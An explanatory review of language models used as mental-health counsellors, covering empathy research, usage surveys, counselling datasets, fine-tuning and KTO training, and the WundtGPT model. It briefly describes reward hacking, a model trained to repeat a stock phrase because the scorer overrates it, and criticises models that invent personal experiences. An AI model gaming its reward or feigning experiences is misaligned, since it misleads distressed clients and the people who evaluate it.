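# Large language models as mental-health counsellors: empathy, questioning and diagnosis

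## Background: counselling, empathy and language models

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Many people now use them to talk about low mood, anxiety, loneliness or a failing relationship, and some developers train models for these conversations. A *counselling model* is a language model trained or instructed to hold supportive conversations about a person's mental health. The *client* is the one seeking help, who may be a clinic's patient, an app's user or, in training and testing, a second language model playing someone in distress.

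### What a counsellor does

A first conversation with a human counsellor usually takes most of an hour. The counsellor explains what stays confidential and what doesn't, and then mostly listens. Where the client's account lacks detail, the counsellor asks questions, such as when the trouble began, what an ordinary day looks like now and who else knows. At some point the counsellor asks directly whether the client has thought about suicide, whether there is a plan and whether home is safe. Before the client leaves, the two agree on a next step, which may be a second appointment, a visit to a doctor or, in an emergency, help the same day. A warm manner makes these tasks easier, but the counsellor still has to do them.

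Counselling in this sense is supportive conversation, often short, about a present difficulty. Psychotherapy is treatment in which a trained therapist uses a method to address a disorder or a long-standing pattern, commonly over months. The distinction is loose, and many practitioners use both words for the same work.

Screening is a quick check to identify people who may have a disorder and need a proper assessment. The PHQ-9, a nine-question form about depression, is a common example. Diagnosis is a clinician's judgement, made after considering other explanations, that a person meets the criteria for a disorder. A *symptom summary* falls between the two and is a written digest of what the client reported, meant for a clinician to read.

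Research on language models often blurs these distinctions. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 studies, many of which try to detect depression or suicidal thoughts in social-media posts. A model that flags a post as depressive has at best screened its writer, because nobody has asked how long the low mood has lasted or whether a bereavement or a thyroid problem explains it.

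### What empathy means

In the 1950s, Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, described empathy as accurately perceiving another person's inner world, including their feelings, as if one were that person, while remembering that one is not. Later writers distinguished several kinds of empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is correctly recognising what another person feels and why. *Emotional empathy* is sharing that feeling or responding to it with concern. *Perceived empathy* is how far the client feels understood, regardless of what the helper thinks or feels.

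In *The empathy cycle*, the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard (1981) described empathy in three steps. First, the client expresses something and the helper resonates with it inwardly. Second, the helper tries to convey that understanding. Third, the client takes it in and feels understood. The client's next words usually contain hints about whether the helper conveyed that understanding, and the cycle starts again.

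Each handover can fail. In a later restatement, *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, Barrett-Lennard (1993) gave ordinary examples, such as a therapist who understands but doesn't want to interrupt, an hour that runs out, or a client who mishears. As a result, when outside judges rate a therapist's empathy from what the therapist said, their ratings usually correlate only weakly with the clients' own ratings, and sometimes not at all. Barrett-Lennard expected the client's experience of being understood to have the most direct link to whether therapy helps. A developer who trains a model on judges' ratings of replies is therefore using a measure that has tracked the client's experience poorly even with human therapists.

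Barrett-Lennard also held that a helper must respond inwardly to the client before expressing empathy. A helper who only notices the client's words and repeats them in a concerned tone has not expressed empathy. By that standard, a language model's reply qualifies only if something in the model resonates, which nobody can currently observe. An observer can check the wording of the reply and how the client interprets it.

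Suppose a woman writes that her mother died in March and that everyone at work keeps telling her how well she is coping. The reply offers condolences and adds that it must be a comfort that people see her strength. It fails as cognitive empathy because she probably meant that she isn't coping and nobody has noticed. But it sounds kind and uses the language of emotional empathy, so someone grading it by tone might give it full marks. We can't assess perceived empathy until she answers, and even then it may be hard to read, because people often thank a helper who has missed the point.

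Human therapists make the same mistake. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, reproduce a moment from the sixth session of a client they call Paula. Her therapist guessed, wrongly, at some self-criticism behind her feelings of failure. Paula fell silent, sighed deeply, waited another 8.8 seconds and said no. A typed chat would have shown the therapist only the "no", without the silence and sigh that warned of it.

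### Does a therapist's empathy help?

Therapist empathy is moderately associated with better client outcomes. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between the two (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33), which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcome. An earlier analysis by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of 0.31 across 59 samples. The strength of the link varied considerably between studies. Ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist had read the client, which suggests that empathy is not mainly a matter of identifying feelings correctly.

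These are correlations, and a client who is already getting better may well rate the therapist more favourably. The therapists were also human, so we can't assume the 0.28 holds for a counselling model without measuring it again there.

The 2023 review also examined *empathic reflections*, replies that offer the client's meaning back to them ("it sounds as though you felt shut out"). Counselling courses teach them as a basic skill. Across 43 samples and 2,710 clients, Elliott and colleagues found practically no relation between the use of these reflections and any sign of benefit, with the largest overall correlation estimated at 0.02. Summary reflections, which draw together several things the client has said, had a slightly higher correlation of 0.15, but this came from so few results that it could easily be due to chance. The underlying studies recorded whether and how often therapists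 reflected, but not how well. The reviewers think that timing matters, as does correcting course when the client signals that a reflection has missed. Language models pick up empathic-sounding sentences more easily than the rest of the skill, and this evidence suggests that such sentences do very little on their own.

### From scripts to language models

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a Rogerian therapist. Weizenbaum had built it to study conversation with machines, not to treat anyone, and was disturbed when users believed it really understood them. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) reports that most mental-health chatbots before the current generation still ran on scripts or decision trees. They rarely produced anything unexpected, and users found them repetitive.

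Researchers then trained small neural networks for single tasks, such as recognising an emotion or mimicking it in a reply. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from those systems to general-purpose language models through 146 studies published between 2020 and May 2024. The newer systems are more fluent and cover far more situations, but they can state false things just as fluently, so many services in use have stayed with rules and older methods.

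Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve these predictions. To write a reply, the model processes the conversation so far, along with any instructions from the operator, and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. It produces condolences after news of a death because such words are likely to come next. This procedure does not require the model to ask a question or check on safety, though training can make both more likely.

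*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of example replies, here usually the counsellor's side of counselling conversations. The model is still trained to predict text, but it now learns to predict how a counsellor would answer, which changes how it replies. ChatCounselor, a model trained on 260 recorded counselling sessions, gave replies that were more interactive than the lists of tips ChatGPT was then known for. However, the model imitates whatever the examples contain. If the counsellors in the data seldom asked about risk, questions about risk will be rare in the model's replies too. The examples also don't show which replies helped the client.

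Training on a reward uses scores instead of examples. The model writes several replies to the same message, a *reward model* (another model, or a scoring rule) rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more probable. The model can therefore learn to write replies that no counsellor in the data ever wrote. It can also learn replies that score well for the wrong reasons, which is known as *reward hacking*. For example, if the reward model scores "that sounds really hard" too highly, training will produce a model that writes it at every turn.

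### Three uses

The same language model can do different jobs. One is to assist clinicians, who read its output and are responsible for it. So far, this work is mostly clerical. In a survey of its members that closed on 1 February 2026, the American Psychiatric Association (2026) found that 20% used AI for clinical notes and 12% for administration, while 40% had not used it in their practice.

A purpose-built support app talks to the client directly, within limits set by its developer. The standard examples are Woebot and Wysa, which both predate current language models. Woebot used short daily dialogues with a fixed set of replies to deliver exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and behaviour. In a controlled trial, it reduced depressive symptoms over two weeks.

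People also confide in general chatbots, in conversations that nobody designed as counselling and that may begin with a question about a work email. Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental-health conditions and had used language models for support. The participants set their own limits, often based on their experience of therapy. They found the chatbot useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts or loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. This is somewhat reassuring, but someone who has never had therapy has less experience on which to base such limits.

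### How many people, and why

Estimates vary, mainly because, as WBUR (2026) points out, "psychological support" has no clear definition. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. The figure was 28% among those aged 18 to 29 and 30% among uninsured adults. Much of this use was looking things up, and only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with a chatbot as they might with a companion. Similarly, one in ten use chatbots for emotional support in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, asked a broader question and counted 27% of US adults who are online as having social interactions with language models.

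*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. This is compatible with a larger share of people confiding in chatbots, since a person can confide in a chatbot once a month and use it for work every day.

The newest figures on young people come from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether the loneliness came first. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship,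 so few of them could have had a chatbot as their only friend.

In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 35% said they had patients who use AI as an auxiliary therapist, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*.

In the KFF poll, 65% of people who used AI for any health question, physical or mental, named quick information or support as a major reason, and 36% named privacy. Some had trouble seeing a provider: 19% could not afford to, and 18% (38% of users under 30) had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. The shortage is far worse in low-income regions, where Purohit and Heuer cite an average of one mental-health professional per 100,000 people, compared with 60 in high-income countries.

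Shame is harder to measure, but the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed valued a listener that would not judge them and that let them disclose things at their own pace. An Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland is consistent with this. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal matters with a chatbot, compared with 37% for a psychologist and 68% for friends.

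Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 36% of US adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who turn to them with depression, and 17% thought the reverse. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, but they too were more likely to think chatbots hurt (41%) than help (23%). Users were more positive. In a KFF survey, 85% of people who had used AI for their mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers. But only 42% of these users went on to see a mental-health professional, so developers cannot rely on a clinician to catch the model's mistakes.

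## Preparing counselling conversations and training on them

Training a model to answer like a counsellor requires examples of counsellors answering, but counselling is confidential. Developers have used recordings of real sessions, public question-and-answer forums, and conversations acted by paid participants, rebuilt from case reports, or written by a language model.

### Where the conversations come from

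Recordings of counselling sessions come closest to what a counselling model will face, because they keep the full length of a session, the client's hesitations and the replies that went wrong. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) used sessions averaging 151 utterances from Alexander Street, which supplies counselling transcripts to academics. Sessions in the recordings behind *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) run to about 180 turns, compared with 10 to 17 in two synthetic sets. When cleaning the transcripts, the researchers dropped short therapist replies such as "Okay" and "Yeah". That makes sense for grading technique, but a model trained on such transcripts would not learn when to say very little.

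Recording a counselling session requires the client's agreement and usually an ethics committee's approval. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) drew on 77 sessions with six clients from an approved treatment study, and the researchers replaced names, places and employers with placeholders. *Words Caught in the Heart* (2026) reports that permission for AnnoMI, a set of transcribed counselling videos, came from the videos' owners rather than the clients. One of the newest sets, described in *MOCC-R1* (2026), also uses counselling videos, which preserve the pauses and sighs that a transcript loses. Some of its clients are real, while counsellors, students or conference participants play the others.

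Forum posts are plentiful and already public. *PsyQA* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) contains 22,346 questions and 56,063 answers from Yixinli, a Chinese mental-health platform. The questions are real people's accounts of their troubles. The answers average 525 characters, and their writers could not ask something and wait for a reply. Of the passages that annotators labelled, 64% were interpretation or direct guidance, and there was no label for questions. State-certified counsellors wrote only 8% of the answers, and volunteers hired by the platform wrote 35%. The people asking knew that their posts would be public, and the platform authorised the research, but this is weaker than individual consent to training a model.

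When actors play the roles, everyone knows that the conversation is for research. *D4* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) used actors to produce depression consultations in Chinese. First, 478 people signed a consent form and described their own symptoms to a simple chatbot; 68 of them reported a diagnosis of depression. Then 201 paid workers acted out consultations based on these profiles, 127 as patients and 74 as doctors, who had a list of 41 symptoms to cover. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists screened the conversations and wrote symptom summaries. Only 1,339 of 4,428 conversations passed the quality checks. D4 covers symptoms thoroughly, including suicidal thoughts, but most of the "patients" were not depressed, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that actors cannot reproduce how real patients express themselves. WundtGPT, a Chinese counselling model, draws on both D4 and PsyQA.

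A case report records why the client came, what the counsellor tried and how it went. *CPsyCoun* (2024) describes a way to turn such reports back into conversations. According to the survey *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a model rebuilt conversations from 3,134 reports covering seven schools of therapy, working in two stages and taking the roles of supervisor and counsellor. The conversations keep the treatment plan from the report, but the model invents the wording. Since the counsellor wrote the report, a developer has to find out separately what the client agreed to.

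Language models supply the most text for the least money. *SMILE* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite PsyQA's questions and answers as 55,165 conversations. To test how much the real material contributes, it also had ChatGPT write 500 conversations from a bare instruction, and these contained 4,174 different words or word fragments. Giving ChatGPT a topic raised this to 6,032, and giving it a real question and answer raised it to 10,447. *SoulChat* (Chen, Xing and colleagues, 2023) expanded 215,813 commissioned questions, with their answers, into 2.3 million training samples.

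More recent projects give the model more guidance. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and applying a multi-turn psychological support dialogue corpus*, had GPT-4o rewrite newer Yixinli posts in three stages: exploration, comfort and action. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Simulating Human-Like Counseling*, expanded 130 real sessions, released with informed consent, into 68,136 conversations. Synthetic text exposes no new clients, but its source material came from real people, so it still raises the question of consent.

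Synthetic clients are also too easy to help. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o score each conversation partly on its emotional effectiveness and discarded the low scorers. Another model judged that clients' distress fell by at least two levels on average in the remaining conversations, as expected after this selection. Du and colleagues describe the clients in their corpus as "hyper-cooperative" and warn that real clients resist, contradict themselves and ignore advice.

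Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PsyDT*, asked four psychology postgraduates and a psychotherapist to rate the quality of 50 conversations from each set. Those rebuilt from case reports scored 5.5 out of 10 for therapy technique, and the SMILE and SoulChat conversations scored about 4.4. However, the rebuilt conversations were less fluent, scoring 0.72 out of 1 against 0.84 and 0.86. The raters strongly preferred Xie and colleagues' own synthetic set, described below.

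The sets also differ greatly in length. In this table, an exchange is one client message and one counsellor message. Most of the figures come from *PsyDial* (Qiu and Lan, 2025).

| Dataset | Origin | Size | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsyQA | Forum | 56,063 answers | 1 |
| SMILE | ChatGPT, from PsyQA | 55,165 | 5.7 |
| SoulChat | ChatGPT, from commissioned answers | 258,353 | 5.9 |
| CPsyCoun | Case reports | 3,084 | 8.1 |
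| Du and colleagues' corpus | GPT-4o, from forum posts | 22,341 | 9.5 |
| D4 | Actors | 1,339 | 21.6 |
| PsyDial | Real sessions, partly rewritten | 2,382 | 37.8 |
| Xinling | Real text sessions, unreleased | 2,382 | 38.7 |

### Masking the client: PsyDial's method

PsyDial is an attempt to keep the shape of real sessions without the client's words. Qiu and Lan started from Xinling, a collection of text sessions from one Chinese counselling platform, which privacy concerns have kept from full release. Their method has four steps:

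1. Retrieve. They took 5,016 long questions from PsyQA as a stock of complaints. For each session, a search model compared everything the client had said with this stock and picked the three closest matches.
2. Mask. They blanked out every client message in full, because they knew of no software that could reliably find sensitive details in counselling text. Two counsellors also went through the counsellor's side and changed names and ages.
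3. Rebuild. GPT-4o received a retrieved complaint and the masked session, and filled in the blanks as the client. A program checked that the counsellor's lines had stayed nearly the same. If their similarity to the originals fell below 0.85, GPT-4o tried again, up to eight times.
4. Refine. The invented client messages did not always fit the counsellor's replies, so GPT-4o rewrote the replies that seemed abrupt, this time leaving the client's side alone.

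GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's computers, therefore never received the client's original messages, but it did receive the parts that the counsellor repeated. In one masked session that Qiu and Lan print, the counsellor quotes the client as saying "I automatically assume everyone who appears in my life is necessary", and in the next reply suggests that the idea came from the family. GPT-4o then wrote a client whose family had taught her that everyone we meet has significance. The refining step removed the quotation, but the finished conversation still contains the belief and its origin. These details wouldn't identify anyone, though a more unusual one might.

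Experts compared 500 finished conversations with the originals and reported that no private content had carried over, so either they saw no traces like this one or they didn't count them. Even if they were right, finding no leaks in 500 conversations is statistically compatible with about a dozen in the full set.

The rebuilding also makes clients more alike. Their vocabulary shrank from 41,231 different words to 21,723. Topic labels assigned by a model rose from 407 to 645 for stress, but fell from 97 to 25 for gender identity and from 21 to 10 for sexual abuse. GPT-4o seems to have replaced some unusual problems with common ones, so a model trained on PsyDial will have fewer examples of the clients who were already rarest in the data.

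To measure the effect on training, Qiu and Lan fine-tuned the same model on each version of the sessions and had GPT-4o choose between the replies. It chose the model trained on the original sessions over models trained on the rebuilt but unrefined ones about 62% of the time. But it chose the PsyDial model, trained on the refined sessions, over the original-session model in 59.5% of comparisons. The second result may overstate the benefit of refinement, because GPT-4o had also done the refining. The refined replies were also longer (31 characters on average, up from 24), and Qiu and Lan found that model judges favour longer replies.

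### The fine-tuning loss

Supervised fine-tuning works in the same way on all these sets. The model receives a conversation up to the point where the counsellor replies, and assigns a probability to each word that the counsellor actually wrote. The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

L = −(1/m) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

Here x is the conversation so far, y₁ to yₘ are the m words of the counsellor's reply (in practice, word fragments), and p is the model's probability for each word given everything before it. Training reduces the average of L over all the replies in the data. The client's words appear only in x, so the model learns to respond to them rather than produce them. Qiu and Lan add up the logarithms within a reply without dividing by m, which gives long replies more weight.

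Suppose a client stops in the middle of a story and the counsellor writes "Go on". The model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "Go" and, after "Go", 0.5 to "on". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 1.15. After some training, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.92 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.57. The probability of the whole reply has risen from 0.10 to 0.32.

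That increase makes every other reply less likely, including ones that might have been just as good, such as "What happened then?". If the counsellor had written something dismissive, training would have made that more likely in the same way.

### What imitation teaches badly

Stock phrases are easy to learn because they recur in so many conversations. In PsyQA, "hug" and "warm" are the words most typical of reassurance. A model trained on D4 gave testers replies such as "I could understand your feelings" and "Hope you get well soon!", but it was much worse at predicting when to use them. Yao and colleagues tested how well a model could predict the topic of the doctor's next line. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.69 for physical symptoms such as sleep and appetite, and only 0.24 for empathy.

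Some personal statements become false when a model repeats them. People who answer on forums often mention their own experience, and in PsyQA the words typical of these passages include "grandpa" and "college". Du and colleagues told GPT-4o to include such self-disclosure, then trained a model on the result. A model judge gave its replies 3.0 out of 10 for self-disclosure, compared with 0.1 for the model trained on SMILE. Du and colleagues count this as a strength, but a language model has no such experiences, so a client who feels less alone after reading about them has been misled. The same replies scored 0.8 out of 10 for gathering information through questions.

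A model also learns the school of therapy practised by the counsellors in its training data. Xinling's counsellors mostly practised client-centred listening, and the model trained on PsyDial does the same. When a licensed counsellor played a doctoral student torn between his thesis and his girlfriend, the PsyDial model mostly reflected his stress back to him, while the model trained on CPsyCoun's case reports kept asking questions and suggested he plan his time. Qiu and Lan consider the listening better, but a client who wants practical help might prefer the questions and planning.

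Xie and colleagues argue that mixing counselling styles makes a model's replies unstable, so they copied a single counsellor. They paid about $2,000 for 12 sessions, with the volunteers' informed consent, and had GPT-4 generate 5,000 conversations in that counsellor's style. All 12 sessions used rational emotive behaviour therapy, which challenges a client's irrational beliefs. The resulting model is more consistent, but it will tend to use the same method for grief or an abusive marriage.

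Culture also carries over from the training conversations. Yao and colleagues caution against simply translating D4, because it follows Chinese habits of expression. Most of the datasets described here are Chinese. A recent exception is *OnCoCo 1.0* (2025), a public set of German and English counselling messages, though its labels are meant for classifying messages rather than training a model to reply.

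Models also copy weak counselling from their training data. To show how well SoulChat listens, Chen and colleagues print a conversation with an exhausted, anxious client. The model tells the client that many people feel this way. When the client objects that nothing they have tried has worked, the model doesn't ask what they tried. It answers, "Don't give up, perhaps you need more time to adjust." Counselling courses try to teach beginners to avoid such premature reassurance, but it appears throughout the data because ChatGPT wrote the replies under instructions to be comforting. Using human replies doesn't necessarily help. The paper on PERM, a reward model for empathy, reports that fine-tuning on them lowered a model's scores.

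Emergencies are rare in the data, and developers often remove them. Chen and colleagues filtered out samples containing words such as "suicide" or "jumping off a building", partly to avoid training on harmful content. Du and colleagues also screened high-risk posts. If one remaining reply in a thousand answers a suicidal client, it contributes only about a thousandth of the average loss, so the model can do well overall while getting that reply wrong. It is then likely to answer a suicidal message as it would answer ordinary sadness, by offering comfort without asking whether the person has a suicide plan.

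The usual tests can miss this. SoulChat and the three models compared with it all received perfect safety ratings, but the test conversations came from SoulChat's filtered data and from SMILE, whose source platform blocks unsafe posts. D4 is better in this respect because its doctors had to ask about suicidal thoughts, although actors played the patients. Du and colleagues prohibit using their corpus in services for real clients and name suicide intervention as an example of irresponsible use.

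## WundtGPT, a counselling model followed from start to finish

WundtGPT is a Chinese counselling model trained on D4's acted consultations and PsyQA's forum answers. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *WundtGPT*, describe its prompt, training and testing in enough detail to follow the whole process, including a conflict they found between showing empathy and asking questions. Their paper dates from June 2024, and the commercial models they compared WundtGPT with are now several generations old, so the scores matter less today than their choices and the problems those choices caused.

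WundtGPT's developers wanted it to help psychologists with diagnosis and to give people who avoid face-to-face appointments a first idea of their condition. They thought earlier counselling models suited neither use because those models mostly listened and comforted. A client seldom knows which symptoms matter to a clinician, so a model that only responds to what the client volunteers will miss some of them.

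### The prompt

WundtGPT receives the same written instruction, or *prompt*, before every conversation. In it, Ren and colleagues tell the model to play an experienced and empathetic psychological doctor named Wundt, presumably after Wilhelm Wundt, the founder of experimental psychology.

The Collection of Questions lists 12 things to find out: age, sex, occupation, marital status, the reason for coming, how the client is doing in different areas of life, how long the trouble has lasted and why, eating and sleep, whether the client can work, study and socialise, physical complaints, mental illness in the family, and any past suicide attempts. Under the Chain of Psychodiagnosis, the model asks for the basic details, then works through the list and ends with a diagnosis, which includes a summary of the answers and an index from 0 to 5 for the risk that the client has a mental illness. The model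 should keep the client on topic and finish within 8 to 20 turns. The Empathy Constraints require replies that respond to what the client said and offer respect, comfort, understanding and emotional support.

The list is a reasonable outline of a first interview, but the item on suicide covers only the past. A client who has never made an attempt but is planning one could truthfully answer no. The risk index is also vague, because the prompt doesn't define its levels. The definitions can't come from D4 either, because it has separate four-level scales for depression and suicide risk.

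### Training on consultations

Ren and colleagues started from LLaMA3-8B-Chinese-Chat, a freely available model with about eight billion adjustable numbers. They fine-tuned it on D4's conversations and symptom summaries, placing the prompt before each conversation and using the loss described in the previous section. They trained on two graphics processors and used LoRA to save computing power. LoRA leaves the original model fixed and trains a much smaller set of added numbers.

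The training ran for 30,000 steps of 16 examples each. D4 contains about 40,000 doctors' lines, so if each line served as one example, the model went through the set about 12 times, which is enough to learn a routine and also to memorise phrases.

WundtGPT accepts at most 1,024 word fragments of input. Yao and colleagues counted an average of 878 fragments in a D4 conversation, and the prompt adds several hundred. Depending on how the model splits Chinese text, the beginning of a long consultation may not fit when the model has to summarise it.

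In their abstract, Ren and colleagues describe the training material as "real conversation between psychologists and patients", but they acknowledge in their section on data that D4's patients and doctors were actors. Yao and colleagues warn that the wording of acted patients is not good enough for classifying depression, and suggest using D4 to build better consultation systems instead. WundtGPT does both consultation and classification, since each consultation ends with a risk index.

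### Recognising an emotion

For cognitive empathy, Ren and colleagues trained part of the model to classify the emotion in a client's message as admiration, anger, approval, caring, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. They report 93% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for RoBERTa, an older language model. However, the RoBERTa figure comes from another group's paper, so the two models may have been tested on different messages.

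The categories come from everyday conversation and leave out shame, guilt and hopelessness, which are common in counselling. An emotion label also doesn't give the reason for the feeling. A model could correctly detect "sadness" in the message from the woman whose mother had died and still congratulate her on her strength. Ren and colleagues don't explain how the detected emotion is supposed to change the reply, and they don't test whether it does.

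### How KTO works

They trained the model for emotional empathy with *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), a method that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Many other methods need pairs of replies to the same message, with the better one marked, whereas KTO needs only single replies tagged as good or bad, which are easier to collect. In tests on general tasks, with models of one billion to 30 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed the leading pair-based method.

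Ren and colleagues tagged PsyQA answers as true (empathetic) or false (not empathetic). KTO then compares two copies of the model: the one in training and a fixed *reference* copy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. For a client's message x and a reply y, the calculation begins with

r = log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

where p is the probability of the whole reply under the model in training and p_ref is its probability under the reference copy. If training has made the reply more likely, r is positive. If it has made the reply less likely, r is negative.

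The reference point, z, estimates how far the model has moved in general. To calculate it, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each message in a batch with a reply that belongs to a different message and average r over these mismatched pairs, using 0 if the average is negative. Each tagged reply then receives a value v:

- if the tag is true, v = λ × σ(β(r − z))
- if the tag is false, v = λ × σ(β(z − r))

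The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, λ is a weight, and β determines how quickly v levels off. The loss is the average of λ − v over all replies. Training reduces it by making replies tagged true more likely, and replies tagged false less likely, relative to the reference point. If the model makes a warm sentence more likely after every message, z rises too and cancels much of the gain. The sentence can still reduce the loss if it is common in replies tagged true and rare in those tagged false.

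Suppose a client writes about an unfinished thesis, and the reply tagged true is 500 word fragments long. Training so far has made each fragment about 2.4% more likely, so r is about 12. If z = 2, λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the value is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. With β = 0.001, the value is σ(0.01) = 0.5025 and the loss is 0.4975, almost the same as the 0.5 it started from. If the same reply were tagged false, the losses for β = 0.1 and β = 0.001 would be 0.73 and 0.5025 respectively, and training would make the reply less likely.

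β also affects how strongly training pushes r upwards. When λ = 1, the strength of this push is β × v × (1 − v).

| r − z | Value, β = 0.1 | Push, β = 0.1 | Value, β = 0.001 | Push, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.025 | 0.500 | 0.00025 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.020 | 0.502 | 0.00025 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.000005 | 0.525 | 0.00025 |

At β = 0.1, the push starts strong but fades to almost nothing. At β = 0.001, it starts a hundred times weaker but hardly fades, so it becomes the stronger of the two once the difference exceeds about 60. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference copy, given enough training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 as a default and suggest values from 0.01 to 0.5 for particular cases. Ren and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 0.1.

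*WundtGPT* calls its combination of emotion classifier and KTO a "reward model", but it contains no separately trained scorer. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to factual accuracy, more fittingly calls KTO's reward, r, an *implicit reward*, because it comes from the model's own probabilities. *Empathy-R1* (2025), by contrast, uses a separate model in training to score replies for empathy. A developer can test such a scorer by giving it a cold reply and a warm one and comparing the scores. With KTO, the tags on the training replies set the standard for empathy, so a check has to begin with them.

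### Where the tags came from

PsyQA has no tags for empathy. Sun and colleagues labelled passages in only 4,012 of the answers, marking the strategy each passage used, such as reassurance or direct guidance. Ren and colleagues added the true and false empathy tags but don't say who assigned them, by what rule, or how many answers received each.

The paper prints one example, tagged true. Someone too soft-hearted to refuse anything asks how to change. The answer calls the writer "a very kind person", explains that people need boundaries, recommends saying no without shame and promises this won't be very difficult. It is friendly but mostly advice, and it contains no questions.

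The WundtGPT paper includes no example tagged false, so it is hard to know what the model learned to avoid. It learned to avoid coldness if the false examples were cold forum answers, but it learned to avoid questions if they included lines from consultations, such as a question about sleep.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also advise choosing the weights so that the examples tagged good together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as those tagged bad. Ren and colleagues gave both kinds the same weight, λ, which meets this advice only if there are similar numbers of each. For tasks such as preventing toxic language, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving the bad examples more weight. The same reasoning applies to counselling, where a harmful reply is usually worse than a bland one.

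### Empathy training pushes out the questions

When Ren and colleagues used KTO to make the replies more empathetic, the model tended to drop its questions and closing summaries. They illustrate this with two versions of a conversation with a client who is miserable about being unable to write an essay.

The version trained at β = 0.1 replies that many students have the same problem and advises the client to relax first and solve it afterwards. It asks one question, whether solving the problem would make the client happy. When the client says that it certainly would, the model repeats its advice and adds, "The world and I love you." The version trained at β = 0.001 asks how long the distress has lasted, and the client says a whole semester. The model then asks about concentration, which has got worse, and about eating and sleep, which are fine.

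The β = 0.1 version sounds like a forum answer. Its odd farewell probably came from PsyQA, where Sun and colleagues found "world" among the five words most typical of reassurance. Forum writers can't wait for a reply and have no reason to summarise anything for a psychologist, so their answers are poor examples of questioning and summarising. KTO made forum-style replies more likely and replies that open with a question less likely.

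On this reading, the conflict was more between two sets of examples than between empathy and questions. D4's doctors showed empathy and asked questions. Yao and colleagues report that empathy accounted for 23% of the topics in the consultations and symptoms for 63%, and that empathy was the most frequent single topic at every level of severity. A developer might avoid much of the loss by tagging as empathetic those replies that acknowledge a feeling and then ask about it. Ren and colleagues don't report trying this.

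Surprisingly, the version with the small β in their example kept the consultation style and the other lost it, although a small β should let the model move further from the D4 consultations. This may be because the push at β = 0.001 starts a hundred times weaker, so the model hardly moved in a short run. But the usual optimisers, the procedures that turn these pushes into changes in the model, rescale weak ones and would remove much of the difference. Ren and colleagues don't report the optimiser or the length of the KTO stage. They also show only one conversation for each β, so the result could be due to chance or a swapped label. A developer would do better to train at several values and count how often each version asks a question than to copy 0.001 from this paper.

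Ren and colleagues prioritised diagnosis over empathy. They reasoned that a preliminary assessment would help people who hesitate to see a psychologist and would leave psychologists more time for treatment. They leave a better balance to future work, but they don't report the final model's β or compare the model with the version before KTO, so it is unclear how much of the empathy training remains.

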